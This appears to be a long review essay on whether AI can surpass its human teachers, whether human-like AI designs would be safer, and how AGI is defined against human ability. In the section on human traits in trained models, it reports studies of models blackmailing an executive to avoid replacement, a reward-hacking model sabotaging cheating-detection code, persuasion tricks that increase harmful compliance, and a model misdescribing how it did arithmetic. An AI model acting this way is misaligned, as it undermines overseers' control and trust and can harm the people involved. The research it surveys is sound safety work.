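One way to do this is to change how the model chooses among the moves it considers likely. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, first proved that under simple assumptions a faithful copy cannot beat its best teacher. Suppose *k* players contribute equally to the training data, and player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). A model that minimises the usual penalty learns the average of these probabilities:

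*f*(*y*|*x*) = [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + *f*₂(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)] / *k*

The model's expected score is therefore the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best of them. For example, if three players score 40, 50 and 60, the model's expected score is 50.

Temperature is a setting that changes how often a model chooses its less likely options. It usually works by raising every probability to the power 1/*τ*, where *τ* is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature close to 0 makes the model choose its most likely option almost every time.

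Suppose that in each position, every player chooses the best move 60% of the time and each of two other moves 20% of the time. A model that copies them exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time. Sampling from the model at a temperature of 0.5 raises this to about 82%, and a temperature of 0.25 raises it to about 98%. If the model always takes the most common move, it finds the best one every time, so it outplays every player it learned from using only moves they already play.

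Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, but it also works with only one teacher if that teacher's mistakes are random. It can also combine different specialities. Suppose three experts each know one subject perfectly and guess among four answers in the other two. Across all three subjects, each expert is right half the time. On any question, averaging their probabilities gives 50% for the correct answer and about 17% for each wrong one, so always choosing the most likely answer gives a perfect score.

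Lowering the temperature makes the model worse in positions where most of the players it learned from make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model that copies them faithfully finds the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move never finds it.

To test whether the effect occurs in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks called ChessFormers on games from the website Lichess. Each network's training games came only from players rated below a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The games were given as text containing the moves and results, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers estimated each network's rating from 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

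At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The lower temperature made the 1000 network choose Stockfish's top move in 30% of positions, up from 23%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that the vote helps most where an individual player might make a serious mistake.

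The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues think that its training games had too little variety, because a player rated 1000 resembles an error-prone version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble an error-prone version of one rated 2000. They found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups, but could measure it only in positions that occurred many times, mostly in openings and endgames. The two successful networks also stopped near 1500, so the limits of a small network playing without a board may partly explain the result.

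Removing errors is only one way for a model to surpass its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call it skill denoising and describe two others. In skill selection, the model follows whichever source is best for the question. In skill generalization, it combines what different sources know to do something none of them could do alone. The chess experiments are about denoising, and Zhang and colleagues stress that these experiments provide no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't have devised.

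### AlphaGo Zero

A system can correct errors that all its teachers share if it learns from results instead of copying its teachers' moves. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go and then from playing itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that after three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

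Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves in human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. The chess programs Maia and Leela later showed the same contrast. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard sequences that Go players had developed over centuries, and later favoured some variations that were new to them.

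Go is unusually well suited to learning from results, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and the rules always determine who has won. Success in Go therefore didn't show that this approach would work in subjects where trying something is slow or success is hard to judge.

### The "era of experience"

Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", and Silver argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI in general should now take this path. They think learning from human data is approaching its limit in mathematics, programming and science, because developers have already used most of the best data and because new discoveries lie beyond what people currently know. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. They argue that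 to go further, a system has to make predictions, act on them and observe what happens.

They have a similar objection to rewards based only on human judgement. If people rate cake recipes by reading them, a model learns to write recipes that look good to the raters, but baking and eating the cakes can show that an odd-looking recipe is the best. One of their examples of learning from results is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated about 100 million more using a program that checks every step.

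Language models have also improved greatly through reinforcement learning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which it trained on problems with checkable answers, without first showing the pretrained model examples of worked reasoning. This training raised the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students from 15.6% to 71%. It is harder to tell whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it already has.

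In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems they couldn't solve before, by giving them many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so training could raise its success rate on a single attempt to 80% without enabling it to solve anything new. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but the original models usually solved more of the problems when both had many attempts. This suggests that training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and made some other solutions harder to find.

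That resembles lowering the temperature, except that reinforcement learning favours the answer that works rather than the most common one. In the chess trap example, rewarding good results would teach a model to choose the move that only 40% of the players found. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct errors that most people share, even if it only selects among abilities that a model already has.

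A longer training run gave a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide variety of problems. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The amount and variety of training may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Both mainly used models much smaller than the leading systems, so neither is good evidence of a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to those systems.

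A system can also pass the best human result without further changes to its weights. In DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), language models propose changes to computer programs, an automatic test scores each program, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve was applied to the problem of how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions but unknown in 11, where the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Its language models had learned from human text, but that text did not contain the new arrangement.

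AlphaEvolve could make progress because a computer can quickly check whether an arrangement of spheres is valid. A doctor may have to wait years to learn whether a treatment plan was the best one, and many other things affect the patient's health in the meantime. Silver and Sutton suggest using signals that are available sooner, such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and letting feedback from users adjust how much each one counts. The system would then learn to improve those signals, which is useful only if they track the patient's health, and only as far as they do.

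## Whether a mind built on the human pattern would be safer

A system that learns from results can find solutions that no person would have thought of, which makes it harder to predict what the system will do. Some safety researchers would therefore keep AI close to human thought, even if it then performs worse. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, made the most explicit proposal of this kind in February 2023 and called it Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm. The company wanted systems "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", with abilities kept near the human range. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

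1. We have long experience of how people reason, how they fail, and when the harm they do stays within acceptable limits.
2. If an AI system reasons as people do, in steps its builders understand, they can predict what it will do and keep its abilities within the human range.
3. A careful user can safely use a system within that range, because our laws and institutions already assume human abilities.
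4. Systems of this kind would therefore be safer than ever more powerful networks that nobody understands.

The emulation copies thought processes without simulating neurons, so it belongs at Marr's middle level. Conjecture did not mind whether a neural network or ordinary code carried out a step, as long as nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. It called any computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic". Builders would use as little Magic as possible and record where they used it. This is the main difference from whole-brain emulation, where the copy would remain a black box and people would trust it because they trusted the scanning and copying to produce something that acts as the original person would.

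Conjecture also gave a test for whether a system qualifies as a CoEm. Replacing the people in any scheme with CoEms should not drastically change how the scheme behaves. The company did not claim that humans are inherently safe or that its design would prevent deliberate misuse. It saw bounded systems as a temporary measure that could speed up research on aligning more powerful ones.

### What Conjecture published afterwards

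The first proposal contained almost no technical detail, because Conjecture did not want to help competitors racing to build more powerful AI. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) added four restrictions. Developers should avoid unlimited scaling, autonomous agents or swarms of them, large black boxes, and training a whole system end to end on a single objective. They would instead build a library of small modules, each for a specific task, with a person supervising.

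*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) divided the work into five phases. The first was Conjecture's *Tactics*, a platform for writing and running programs that call language models. The second was CTAC, a programming language in which a line of code can send a request to a language model and store the answer for later lines to use. A person can read such a program before it runs, pause it while it runs, or inspect the record afterwards.

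For the third phase, combining many small programs into a large system, Leahy and Alfour took inspiration from Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager wrote each skill it learned as a short piece of code, and later skills could reuse earlier ones. The language model acted on the game only through this code, so a person could read everything the agent had learned to do. But the collection soon became untidy. Voyager wrote sensible skills for crafting a chest or mining coal, but also one for safely catching exactly five fish and a second version of a skill for mining five coal ores. Leahy and Alfour thought the main problem of this phase was keeping such a library orderly.

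The fourth phase was about controlling what the language model itself knows. Its most ambitious idea was an "empty" language model, trained on patterns without facts, to which developers would add facts one at a time while checking what the model inferred from each. Leahy and Alfour said this was too expensive for them to attempt. The fifth phase was Cognitive Emulation itself. They said they had done a fair amount of work on it, but put off explaining what human cognition is and how to achieve it in software.

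Conjecture never turned that explanation into a published design that others could test. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, who had co-founded and run Conjecture, announced that the project was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for restrictions on superintelligent AI. Conjecture left behind some tools and an argument, but no public evidence that a system built this way would be capable or safe.

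### How well we know people

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, disputed the first premise in a comment on the original proposal. He argued that we don't know how to build safe systems even out of people, and cited the companies racing to develop AI. Each consists of humans with ordinary abilities, yet Conjecture itself thought that together these companies were endangering everyone.

Conjecture's claim was more modest than that objection suggests. Conjecture argued that people know more about when human thinking works tolerably, or does only limited damage, than they know about when any other kind of mind would. This is hard to deny. An employer can guess that a tired accountant will make more mistakes and that one in debt may be tempted to steal, and can guard against both.

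But the argument needs both the employer's practical knowledge of people and knowledge of the mechanism of human reasoning, which an engineer would need to reproduce it. Dealing with people does not reveal that mechanism, and after forty years of work on Soar, its developers still consider it incomplete. The employer's knowledge was also gained with people who have bodies, fear punishment and care what others think of them, so it may not apply to a program that shares only their way of solving problems.

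### Whether the bounds would hold

The second premise was hard to assess without a design. Readers of the proposal asked what the building blocks would be, and which existing systems were both powerful and understandable. They also questioned whether understanding a system's present abilities would let people predict its future ones. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would know what the child can do now, but might not be able to predict what the same person could do at thirty.

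The published tools partly address this. If a program contains twenty steps, each either readable code or a narrow request to a language model, its builders know much more about it than they would about a single network that does everything. But they still do not know how the model answers each request. A model asked only to summarise a document could leave out an important warning, and the program around it would carry on as designed. Conjecture accepted that some Magic would remain, so the system's safety depends on how much harm the opaque steps could do.

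A system could exceed human ability overall even if each step it takes is within human ability. Suppose a program reasons as well as a competent engineer but ten times as fast, and its owner runs 1,000 copies day and night. Together they do 240,000 hours of engineering a day, as much as 30,000 people working eight hours each. This would break Conjecture's restrictions of July 2023, which exclude swarms of agents, but the operator has to follow those restrictions, and human-like reasoning does nothing to enforce them. Leahy acknowledged the problem in a 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute. He expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by changing some of its settings, and thought that the case for its safety would then no longer hold.

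This also weakens the third premise, because rivals could copy the design and remove the limits. Leahy's plan was to keep the systems secure, work with governments, and offer other groups economic benefits in return for not building AGI. Critics replied that just knowing the new design worked might lead others to reproduce it with less caution. Leahy later described the choice between understandable and opaque systems as ultimately political. On that view, keeping AI safe would depend largely on regulation, and Cognitive Emulation would be a useful alternative that regulators could permit. Having an alternative would make a ban on opaque systems easier to accept, which is valuable, but this is a weaker claim than that the design itself is safe.

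### Human reasoning without human drives

People also lie, and some seek power over others. Conjecture answered that emotions, values and desires are mostly separate from reasoning, so builders could largely leave them out. It observed that people can direct their effort at almost anything, from running an experiment to finishing a video game a second faster, and hoped that an emulation could take on goals in the same way.

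In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes a similar separation between two systems in the brain. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no useful knowledge and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives, such as hunger, curiosity and the instincts behind friendship and guilt. Its signals train the rest of the brain in what to want.

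Byrnes thinks engineers could reproduce the Learning Subsystem without the social instincts, because the learning is what makes a system capable. The result would learn and plan like a human mind, but its drives would be whatever its programmers wrote. He expects that, by default, it would care about people as little as a psychopath does. This is a problem for Conjecture's proposal, because leaving out the human drives would remove ambition and spite but also the conscience that much of our trust in other people depends on. The comparison with psychopaths would not apply if the system had no drives at all and only carried out short tasks set by a person. Conjecture's ban on autonomous agents suggests it wants a system like this, but its wish to have the system do science or run a company suggests otherwise.

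Byrnes therefore treats brain-like AGI as a danger to prepare for, and does not recommend it as a safe design. In one research programme he describes, researchers would learn how human social instincts work and build something similar into a machine. This would not guarantee good behaviour, because people with normal social instincts still cheat and fight wars. In another programme, researchers would give the machine motives designed for safety, which need not resemble human ones.

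Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that builders could leave out the drives. He argues that any generally intelligent agent needs curiosity, self-motivation and some urge to preserve itself, because it will constantly face situations that its instructions don't cover. Even a robot waiter, in his view, would need autonomy, imagination and lifelong learning. These qualities make an agent useful, but also able to deceive, disobey and cause harm. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible, and that the most we can expect, as with well-behaved people and trained animals, is behaviour that nearly everyone affected finds acceptable nearly all the time.

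This conclusion depends partly on Minai's definition of general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf. Under that definition, a system that only served other people's goals would not count, however many subjects it mastered. The usual definition of AGI has no such condition. Minai also infers too quickly that a system able to deceive is likely to do so. An honest accountant knows how to hide money but doesn't steal, mostly because of character and partly because of auditors. Minai shows that useful agents will have dangerous abilities, but not how often they will use them.

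Minai nevertheless thinks that agents should become more like animals and people. He expects artificial agents to be far harder to understand than bats or octopuses, which at least share our need to eat and avoid injury. A more natural design would help agents and people understand what the other wants. He would also teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do, rather than after the system has acquired vast knowledge. A child who learns to control tantrums carries that restraint into adulthood, when losing control could do more damage. Minai admits that stress or bad influences could undo this training, as they can in humans. He also warns that artificial minds would be easy to copy and modify, so human-like agents would soon be in circumstances no human has faced.

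### Borrowing particular features of the brain

A more selective approach is to copy only the brain features that help with a specific safety problem. Patrick Mineault and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, assess seven ways of doing this. Some are close to present practice, such as adapting neuroscience methods to study artificial networks. Others would need data on a scale that nobody has collected, such as building detailed simulations of whole animals, brain and body, or inferring the brain's training objectives from recordings.

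A neural network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues showed natural images to mice, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and worked out which images the mouse brain represents as similar. They then trained an image classifier with a penalty for internal representations that departed from the similarities found in the mice. The classifier was as accurate as before on ordinary images, considerably better on noisy ones, and harder to fool with deliberately altered images.

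Engineers can test such a feature separately and discard it if it doesn't help, without first understanding a whole mind. However, making a network see more as an animal does doesn't make it more honest. The proposal to infer the brain's training objectives, which resembles Byrnes's plan to study social instincts, bears more directly on motives but is among the hardest to carry out. Minai considers several of the methods too ambitious for now, because detailed models of the brain and body are becoming feasible for fruit flies but remain prohibitively difficult even for rodents.

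### Imitation as a source of danger

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural networks, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that building AI to act like people is itself dangerous. People want to survive, and they sometimes deceive others to get what they want. A system trained to imitate them can pick up both tendencies and might act on them with much greater ability than any person has. Training by reward can produce the same behaviour without any human example, because a system earns no further reward once it is switched off.

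The proposed alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals in the world. It would only explain observations and answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and the other would use those theories to work out the answers. The system would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not necessarily that it is true.

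A made-up example shows how this differs from imitation. Suppose 70% of a certain kind of product are safe. Every maker of a safe product calls it safe, and so do 80% of the makers of unsafe ones, so 94% of makers (70% + 0.8 × 30%) call their product safe. A system that faithfully imitates the makers will therefore call products safe 94% of the time, repeating the dishonest claims along with the true ones. A system that models why the makers say this will allow for the dishonesty and estimate that a product described as safe has about a 74% chance (70/94) of being so.

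Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop this idea. When he announced it, he compared the planned system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one. One intended use is as a guardrail. Before an ordinary AI agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

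The proposal shares some of Cognitive Emulation's weaknesses. A user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Competitors may also prefer systems that act on their own, because such systems are more profitable. Nobody has yet shown that a system can reach the necessary level of understanding without developing goals, for example because it has to decide which questions are worth its computing time. The plan does spare its builders from having to separate good human drives from bad ones.

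Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had raised a different problem with imitation in a 2015 post, *Against mimicry*. He considered a seemingly safe system that predicts what its user would do and then does it, so it never tries to achieve anything the user would not. Such a system can fail because real copies are imperfect and the goal of resembling a person does not specify which differences matter. In chess, a strong player may sacrifice her queen because she sees a win four moves later. A copy that has learned to make the sacrifice but can't find the follow-up will lose the queen, and would have done better with a duller move that she would never have played. A system copying a surgeon's boldest operations could fail in the same way. Christiano preferred to train systems on people's evaluations of what they do, which lets a less skilled system choose actions suited to its own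 abilities. However, a system trained this way may learn to produce whatever its evaluators like.

### Human traits in trained models

Language models offer some evidence on these disputes, because they learn mainly from human text and nobody has deliberately removed the human drives from it. In *Call Me a Jerk* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested whether techniques for persuading people also work on a model. In 28,000 conversations, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. The model complied 33% of the time when they simply asked, and 72% when they used a technique such as appealing to authority or first getting it to agree to something milder. Knowledge of human psychology therefore helped predict the model's behavior, as Conjecture's first premise would suggest, but the behavior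 it predicted was a weakness that anyone could exploit.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, reported more serious behaviour. They gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The blackmail also doesn't prove that the models had copied a human fear of death, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, and a model might also choose blackmail because it fits a story with an affair and a deadline.

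Two studies from 2026 come closer to identifying the cause. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words. In a similar blackmail test, strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model resort to blackmail more often, and strengthening the pattern for calm made it do so less often. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything, but the experiment indicates that concepts learned from human writing help control its behavior.

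In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding documents in which AI behaves well reduced the share of bad choices on their test from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect remained after further training. This supports Bengio's view that models absorb motives from their training text, though the examples here were of AI systems, not people. It also suggests that choosing more carefully what models imitate would be easier than giving up imitation. The models were small, and the test measured what they said they would do, not how they acted.

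Byrnes views imitation more favourably. He argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models behave as tolerably as they do because training makes them directly reproduce what people do in the text. A brain-like system that learned mainly from reward would instead observe people and copy them only when that served its own ends, so he expects it to be more ruthless than today's models. He and Bengio disagree partly because they compare imitation with different alternatives. Copied human motives look dangerous to Bengio, who compares them with a system that has no goals, and comparatively reassuring to Byrnes, who compares them with an agent that pursues reward without any regard for people.

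Current models are still not the kind of system Conjecture wanted. It hoped to copy human reasoning without most human motives, whereas language models have acquired many human traits but often reason in other ways. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added by a different method. Someone who expects a model to resemble a person may correctly predict that flattery will work on it but be wrong about how it reached an answer.

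The resemblance can also help developers correct a model's misbehaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave elsewhere. In 12% of attempts, it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. One explanation is that in human writing, people who knowingly cheat in one matter are often dishonest in others, so training a model to cheat also makes it more likely to adopt such a person's other traits. The researchers then added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated on the tests, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

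## Human ability as the definition of general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI require a system to perform well but don't specify how it must think. They differ on whether it must perform as well as people, and this difference dates back to the term's earliest uses. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, and it became the title of a book that described AGI, without mentioning people, as solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones.

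### The case for using people

Nearly everyone accepts people as an example of general intelligence, and no other example is as widely accepted. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from human cognition. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) adds that a pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence, although it calculates better than any person. These two clear examples let researchers discuss the cases in between before they agree on an exact boundary.

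The comparison is also practical. Employers divide work into tasks that people can do, so a system that matched people at every cognitive task could take on most work that doesn't need a body. Managers and legislators can understand this standard without training in AI. Researchers can borrow tests from psychologists, who have spent more than a century measuring human abilities. They can also limit their tests to tasks that people can do, since the list of possible tasks is otherwise endless.

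Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that phrases such as "as good as a person" leave open which people, which tasks and under what conditions. Burnell and Hendrycks, with their colleagues, have each tried to specify these details.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues published their framework at Google DeepMind in March 2026. Drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, they divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

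- perception, which takes in information from the senses or from text
- generation, which produces speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention, which focuses on part of a scene, a task or a train of thought
- learning, which gains knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction
- memory, which stores and retrieves information over time
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions
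- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, which include planning, holding back an impulse and switching between ways of thinking.

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would fail at some tasks most people can do. They measure what a system achieves, not how it does it, which corresponds to Marr's top level. A system could therefore score well on memory without storing information the way a brain does.

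In the first of the evaluation's three stages, researchers test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty, and the tasks should vary in format and difficulty. They should also stay private, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma). Burnell and colleagues set this minimum because real work relies on knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and improve at school.

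Finally, the researchers build a profile of the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and only 20% at learning, a difference that an average would hide. If it scores below the human median on even one faculty, Burnell and colleagues say it has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. If it scores above the median on all ten, it can match at least half of the sample. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. The researchers would still want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

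By these thresholds, most people have significant cognitive weaknesses too. Half of the sample is below the median on any given faculty, and if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The true share is larger because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, but it would still be well short of half. A system that passed this test would be more evenly capable than a typical adult.

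Tools make it harder to compare AI systems with people. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test whole systems, including built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the separate parts and people use the whole system. They acknowledge that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

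They leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, and they want separate tests of what a system tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. They say that current tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good tests are public. Because they have published only hypothetical profiles, the framework does not yet show how much progress there has been towards AGI.

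### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues, who had already scored two real systems, define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived by applying factor analysis to a century of test results. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treated each group as a sign of an underlying ability. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a system's score.

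| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as expected, since their weights stay fixed during use. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed only these two models. OpenAI has released several more since GPT-5, so the 57% is weak evidence about the systems people use now.

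Because the points are added together, a system that could never remember anything new could still score 90%. A doctor who forgot every patient on leaving the room would not be 90% as good as a good doctor. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score pulls down the result. In general knowledge, GPT-4 had full marks in four areas and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average was 80, but its geometric mean was given as 6.3. A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, and the published figure matches the result of replacing the zero with 0.0001. Penalising gaps makes sense, but the size of this penalty is arbitrary, since replacing the zero with 0.01 would have given about 16.

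Factor analysis works from differences between people, so an ability that all healthy adults share to much the same degree has little effect on the results. An AI system could therefore lack an ability that the theory provides no test for. Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues used psychology more than most AI researchers. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have largely argued about general intelligence without consulting the research on testing it in people.

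That research centres on *g*, a single factor that accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks people can do. A factor common to all these tasks may have no bearing on tasks that no person can do.

### Whether people are general

In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people do not have general intelligence, so human-level AI would not be AGI. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Machines can estimate a person's age and whether they smoke from an image of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and he thinks no unaided person could learn to do these things. Human-level AI might not even be able to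 multiply 317 by 913, since most people can't do that in their heads.

Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural networks, uses a thought experiment to illustrate something no human brain could learn well. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, where most connections link nearby points in the image. Suppose someone cut the nerve in infancy and inserted a device that scrambled the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun says it would never learn to see as well. Similarly, convolutional networks, which also assume that neighbouring points are related, do worse on scrambled images. A network in which every input connects to every unit learns equally well from scrambled and unscrambled images.

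LeCun returned to the subject in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. The paper argues that evolution specialised people for survival in the physical world, and that we seem general to ourselves because we cannot see what we are missing. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, but it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. The paper argues that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, and that humans are bad at it.

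Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that the brain, like a Turing machine, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

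The fraction is certainly tiny. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for assigning a yes or a no to each combination. Most have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise all its answers. But this limit applies to machines as well as people. It shows that nothing with a finite memory is universal, which Hassabis had not denied.

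Much of the dispute is about the word "general". A general practitioner treats many kinds of illness but not all of them, and AGI can be general in the same sense. Yampolskiy's stricter meaning makes AGI identical to superintelligence, so he concludes that the debate over how quickly one would lead to the other is settled by definition. But the definition doesn't affect how long engineers would need to get from a system that matches people to one that can learn everything learnable.

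Goldfeder and colleagues argue more convincingly that developers who aim for human ability may neglect valuable abilities humans don't have. They would replace AGI with the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that could learn to outdo people at anything people can do and could also learn useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. This goal still needs human performance as a threshold, and they don't specify what counts as useful.

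Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each. This argument assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, but some tasks can share what a network has learned, as addition and calculations with months do in Llama. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help one another, but warn that unrelated tasks can interfere with one another.

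### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that does not refer to people at all. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote the intelligence Υ of an agent *π* as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. An environment receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most but complex ones still contribute.

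Suppose there were only two environments, each with a left and a right button. In the first, pressing left always earns a reward. In the second, left earns a reward on odd turns and right on even turns. Real programs would be much longer, but let the shortest ones here be 3 and 5 bits, which gives weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Three agents would score as follows:

| Agent | *V* in the first | *V* in the second | Υ |
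|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Always alternates, starting with left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 |
| Works out the rule, losing 5% of rewards while learning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.148 |

The learner ranks first even though it is not the best in either environment. The agents with fixed habits have the same unweighted average, but the formula gives a higher score to the one that does better in the simpler environment.

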